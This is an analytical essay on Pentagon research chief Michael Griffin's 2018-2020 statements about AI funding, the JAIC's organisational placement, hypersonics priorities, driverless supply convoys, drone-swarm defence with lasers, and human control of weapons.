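The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, returned to the problem in 2022, four years after Griffin told Congress about a number he couldn't verify. It compared the department's plans and guidance with established good practice and interviewed officials. It found that the department still lacked a complete process for keeping track of its AI projects and had not fully defined who was responsible for what. The department accepted GAO's recommendations.

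### Out of the CIO's office and into R&E

Congress removed the JAIC from the CIO's control in the 2021 defense authorization act and had the center's director report to the deputy secretary, who could settle disputes between the services, R&E and the CIO. A department memorandum of August 2021 also gave the JAIC authority to buy technology itself.

In 2022 the department merged the JAIC with its data and digital-service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The deputy secretary's memorandum, *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, gave the office the JAIC's buying authority and a legal right of access to all the department's data. The head of the office reported directly to the deputy secretary. When Deasy started in 2018, he had no legal right of access to all the department's data and no chief data officer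 on his staff.

In August 2025, five years after Griffin left, the department placed the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, under R&E, where he had seemed to expect the JAIC to go. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg presented the move as a step towards a more unified AI effort across the department.

This is weak evidence that he was right in 2018. Shanahan had to decide where to start a small center that lacked staff, data and shared computing, and the CIO was at least responsible for the computing. Feinberg was moving an established office that already had its own data officials and could buy its own technology, so R&E would gain both. The 2025 move does suggest that the department no longer saw a strong reason to keep delivering AI separate from researching it.

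## What Griffin said about funding and fielding AI

Griffin spoke most about AI in April 2018, when his staff were still planning the center that later went to the CIO. He testified to Congress, answered lawmakers' questions in writing and appeared at public events. Lying to Congress is a crime even without an oath, and the printed records of the two April hearings mention none, so his testimony deserves more weight than what he said at public events. His staff probably helped draft the written answers, which are more cautious than his spoken remarks.

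### Hypersonics first

Griffin ranked hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, above every other technology. "There has to be a first, and hypersonics is my first," he said in a March 2018 speech, according to Ambrose. At the Hudson Institute on 13 April, he said that Chinese hypersonic missiles could fly above America's air defenses and below its missile defenses to hit aircraft carriers thousands of kilometers away. The United States had no equivalent weapon and would not see the missiles coming over the ocean until very late. In a crisis, it might have to accept Chinese aggression or use nuclear weapons.

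He offered no comparable scenario for AI. On 9 April, at a conference held by the think tank New America, he called the technology "an infant" but said the United States could not leave its possible advantages to others, according to *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare* (Broadway, 2018). In the same talk he said there might be an AI arms race, "but we are not yet in it" (Center for Public Integrity, 2018). He meant this as a complaint, because he thought America's adversaries already understood the uses of machine learning.

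On 18 April Senator Gary Peters suggested to Griffin that being first in AI might be everything. Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI was critical and that the United States had to lead in it, but that he did not want to become "overly occupied with the new shiny object".

Eleven months later, when someone at a conference on laser weapons asked how AI could help such weapons, Griffin replied that what he knew about AI would fit "on the back of a tiny postage stamp", C4ISRNET reported. He was joking, and went on to give a reasonable answer. But he was relying on others for expertise in AI, and the official meant to lead that work for him had not yet started. Eight days later he told a House subcommittee in a prepared statement, *Statement of Michael D Griffin* (Griffin, 2019), that this official would report directly to him and his deputy. He made this exception to his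 office's usual structure because AI was important and spanned so many fields.

Schmidt, testifying beside Griffin at the House Armed Services Committee on 17 April, said that AI was "first among a number of firsts" for him. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and most of the Pentagon's contractors could not yet do AI work. Schmidt had run Google and still advised its parent company, while Griffin had spent much of his career on missiles and spacecraft, so each man gave priority to the field he knew best. Their priorities also differed in kind, since Griffin was worried about a particular weapon that China had and the United States did not, and Schmidt about a technology that could improve almost everything the department did.

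The 2020 budget request was the first that Griffin could do much to shape, because the department had nearly finished the 2019 budget when he arrived. He told the Hudson audience that the existing multi-year plan contained "exactly zero dollars" for the new priorities. That was wrong for AI at least, since DARPA had already planned to spend about $90 million a year on its main applied AI project. The department announced these requests in March 2019 and February 2020:

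| Technology | 2020 request | 2021 request |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonics | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Autonomy | $3.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| AI | $927 million | $841 million |

The department asked for almost three times as much for hypersonics as for AI in 2020, and nearly four times as much in 2021, which fits Griffin's ranking. Autonomy, which includes unmanned vehicles, fits it less well because it was the largest of the three requests in 2020. The autonomy request fell steeply in 2021, which suggests that officials changed what they counted. The totals are a rough guide to priorities because missiles are expensive to test, and Griffin planned about 40 hypersonic flight tests over the next few years. He also reported that the department was nearly doubling its five-year plan for hypersonics, from $6 billion to $11.2 billion.

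### Larsen's objection

Griffin wanted companies to develop AI for their own markets and the department to pay for adapting it to military needs. He told the House committee, "We are trying to build up AI to solve defense problems," and he expected the difficulty of those problems to attract specialists from industry. He also expected venture capitalists to invest in the department's priorities once they saw it funding them.

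Representative Rick Larsen thought this missed the point. He said the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space programme, but companies were already leading in AI and quantum computing. He asked whether the government could invest enough to "set the foundation", or whether it would have to depend on companies that might not want its help.

Schmidt answered that defense money had helped start many of the industries he had worked in, and that DARPA was still funding important research. Larsen replied that he was worried about the foundational technology rather than any single military program. As his time ran out, he asked for "a better answer". Schmidt then said that grants from DARPA and the National Science Foundation had supported him as a graduate student, and argued that more basic research would indirectly help the military.

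This still did not answer the objection. Griffin had explained how the department could use technology it did not control, and Schmidt how the government had helped to create it, but neither explained what the department would do if the company with the best system refused to sell it or set conditions on its use. Google's employees were already protesting against Project Maven, and when Representative Elise Stefanik raised this, Schmidt predicted that the industry would agree on principles for acceptable uses. Griffin did not comment. In 2026 the strongest AI models still come from private companies, so Larsen's question is more pressing than it was then.

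Griffin had a better case for spending defense money on hardware. In a written answer to Representative Mike Gallagher, he noted that software's share of venture capital had risen from 55% in 2006 to 92% in 2017. Hardware could take 8 to 12 years to develop, longer than most venture investors would wait. If investors were already funding software heavily, the department could do more good by paying for the chips, sensors and lasers they neglected.

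### Flexible accounts, steady research and foreign talent

The department plans its budget about two years ahead, but nobody can predict which experiments will succeed. Griffin told the Senate committee in writing that this made it hard to set aside money for putting a successful technology into use. Since he could not redirect most of the department's money himself, he asked Congress for flexible accounts, at department and service level, to pay for prototypes, experiments and testing. He also wanted a higher limit on how much officials could move between programmes without formal approval, because waiting for approval could delay an upgrade by up to two years.

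Congress would have to give up some control over spending in return. When Representative Mac Thornberry, the House committee's chairman, wondered how to persuade the lawmakers who allocate the money, Schmidt suggested a small fund that they could inspect every six months. Griffin asked lawmakers to judge outcomes rather than check each step. That works for a laser with a target power and a deadline, but is harder to apply to early AI research, where perhaps nobody knows what a good outcome would look like.

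In his written answers, Griffin supported "robust" funding for basic research and listed AI first among the fields that needed it. The department was by then the third-largest funder of basic science at universities, and its research projects also trained students it might later hire. In his prepared statement to the senators, Griffin warned that stopping and restarting programmes would slow discovery.

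Griffin was more outspoken about immigration. At a panel in Washington in 2018, Inside Defense reported, he said that computing power was nice to have but the country needed a "climate which wants to attract the best minds". He said the country had become less welcoming since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He named no policy, though the Trump administration, which had appointed him, was considering new limits on skilled workers' visas. In a written answer to Heinrich, he recommended hiring the best people from around the world while guarding against the unintended transfer of critical research.

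Griffin opposed broad restrictions on AI exports. He believed that restrictions on American space technology had led other countries to build and sell their own, and he feared that the government was about to repeat the mistake with AI. "We should not wall off artificial intelligence," he told the House subcommittee in 2019, although he said the government might protect certain data sets. The hard part of this policy was deciding which data sets to protect, and he gave no test for that. He also wanted more counterintelligence at universities.

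### Prototypes before requirements

The Pentagon normally writes detailed requirements for a weapon, then pays a company to meet them. Griffin wanted to reverse the order:

1. Engineers build a rough prototype and test it until it breaks.
2. They fix it and repeat the process until it works reasonably well.
3. Soldiers, sailors or pilots try an operational prototype and report what they need.
4. Officials write the requirements for the production version, now that they know what is possible.

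Griffin told the senators that an official who has to write requirements first will never ask for something that might be impossible. The department therefore orders what it already knows how to make, which may arrive years later and out of date.

At Hudson he gave examples of how fast the old way could be. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, flew 32 months after the contract award, and a team on which he was project engineer intercepted a booster rocket from space after 16 months of work. He admitted that the interceptor was only a demonstration and far too heavy for use in war. Both examples were also successes, and fast projects that failed would be less likely to come up in a speech.

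His method suits AI in one respect, because developers must see how a model behaves before they know what to ask of it. But a prototype that works in a trial may fail when the weather, the terrain or the enemy changes, so testing with a few operators isn't enough. Griffin told the House committee that he wanted to cut "the number of people who think they have a right to an opinion", not the number of engineering tests. He did not say whether those people included the lawyers and safety reviewers who examine new weapons.

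### Driverless supply convoys

Peters told Griffin that self-driving cars were AI's "moonshot". Griffin replied that the Army would have self-driving vehicles in war zones before they appeared on city streets. A supply truck would need only a fairly simple driving algorithm, because it would not have to deal with pedestrians or road signs. He thought such vehicles could be an early success for military AI.

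Griffin told the senators that it would also save lives. He said 52% of casualties in war zones were soldiers "basically delivering the mail", by which he meant food, fuel and other supplies. He had heard Mattis use the example and added the number himself, without giving a source. An Army study of mobile nuclear reactors, published that October, attributed the same percentage of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan to hostile attacks on land transport missions. That was about 18,700 of some 36,000 casualties over nine years, including the wounded. If Griffin had this estimate in mind, he described it too narrowly, because land transport covers more than supply runs.

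His forecast was wrong. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three months after Griffin left office. At the time, soldiers were still testing trucks that followed a human-driven vehicle. As of 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in many American and Chinese cities, while the Army still relies mainly on human drivers for its convoys.

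Griffin was right that city streets are full of people and signs, but they also have advantages for a self-driving car. A company can map every street in detail, keep its cars in familiar areas, and send someone to help a car that gets stuck. A military truck may have to cross broken ground without a reliable map or satellite signal, while an enemy puts obstacles and bombs in its way. Waymo also had billions of dollars and one main product. The Army had to buy its trucks through the slow process that Griffin himself blamed for holding back good technology, but he did not account for that process in his forecast.

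### Drone swarms

Griffin's other main argument for AI was defense against large groups of drones. After a small swarm attacked a Russian air base in Syria in January 2018, he told the New America audience that he doubted weapons under human direction could stop 103 drones, and asked whether they could stop 1,000. At Hudson he compared the defenders to a Second World War bomber crew, who might fight off six enemy fighters but not 106.

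Griffin thought laser weapons were close to being an effective defense, because they can fire many times and move quickly between targets. The harder task was deciding what to shoot first. For example, a ship might have one laser that turns 10 degrees a second and needs two seconds to destroy a drone. Drone A is 10 degrees to the right of where the laser points and will hit the ship in 10 seconds. Drone B is 20 degrees to the left and will hit in 11 seconds, and drone C is 50 degrees to the right and will hit in 16. The table shows when the laser would finish with each drone.

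| Order of fire | Drone A (hits at 10 s) | Drone B (hits at 11 s) | Drone C (hits at 16 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 s | 8 s | 17 s, too late |
| A, C, B | 3 s | 18 s, too late | 9 s |
| **B, A, C** | **9 s** | **4 s** | **15 s** |
| B, C, A | 19 s, too late | 4 s | 13 s |
| C, A, B | 13 s, too late | 18 s, too late | 7 s |
| C, B, A | 21 s, too late | 16 s, too late | 7 s |

Only one of the six orders saves the ship. If the gunner starts with A, the natural choice because it needs the smallest turn and will arrive first, either B or C gets through. Ten drones can be targeted in about 3.6 million orders, and for 103 drones the number of orders has 164 digits.

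Griffin called this a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The comparison is fair, because the time the laser spends turning depends on the order of its targets. But he was wrong to say that "you can prove that there is no optimal solution available to you". The number of possible orders is finite, so an optimal one must exist. A ship has only seconds to find it while the drones keep moving, and no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every large case. By 2006 researchers had found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, but the work would have taken a single processor more than a century.

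Griffin's practical conclusion that the defenders should settle for a "pretty good" solution still holds despite the mistake. Mathematicians can prove that some fast methods always come within a fixed margin of the shortest route. But a small margin can be too large in battle. In the example, firing in the order A, B, C takes two seconds longer than the best order, which is long enough for drone C to hit the ship.

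Griffin hoped that AI could learn to give priority to drones that were nearer, faster or heading for more important targets. This step may not need machine learning, because ordinary optimisation software can also search for a good order of fire. AI may be more useful for recognising and tracking the drones. Griffin also mentioned that use at New America, according to Defense Daily.

### Human control and the risks of AI

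In March 2019 Griffin said that choosing targets for a laser in a swarm attack would be far beyond "any human fire control person", C4ISRNET reported. A person might still give permission to start firing and leave the order of targets to a computer, or might supervise the computer and be able to stop it. Griffin didn't say which he wanted. He seems to have said little in office about human control of weapons, and he did not discuss it at either April hearing or at Hudson.

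The department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it let machines under human supervision select and attack targets when defending crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided the targets were not people. Griffin's laser would probably have met those conditions. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, went further than the directive in March 2019, when he said that humans would always stay in the loop, according to Defense One (2019). If he meant that a person would approve every shot, his statement would be hard to reconcile with Griffin's account of a swarm attack.

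When Griffin talked about risk, he usually meant the risk that China or Russia would get ahead, but he also acknowledged some weaknesses in the technology. He told the House subcommittee in 2019 that DARPA's work would make AI "less brittle" and a more reliable partner for human operators, and he warned that adopting AI would give attackers new ways into military networks. He treated both weaknesses as engineering problems and did not suggest that either was a reason to slow down.
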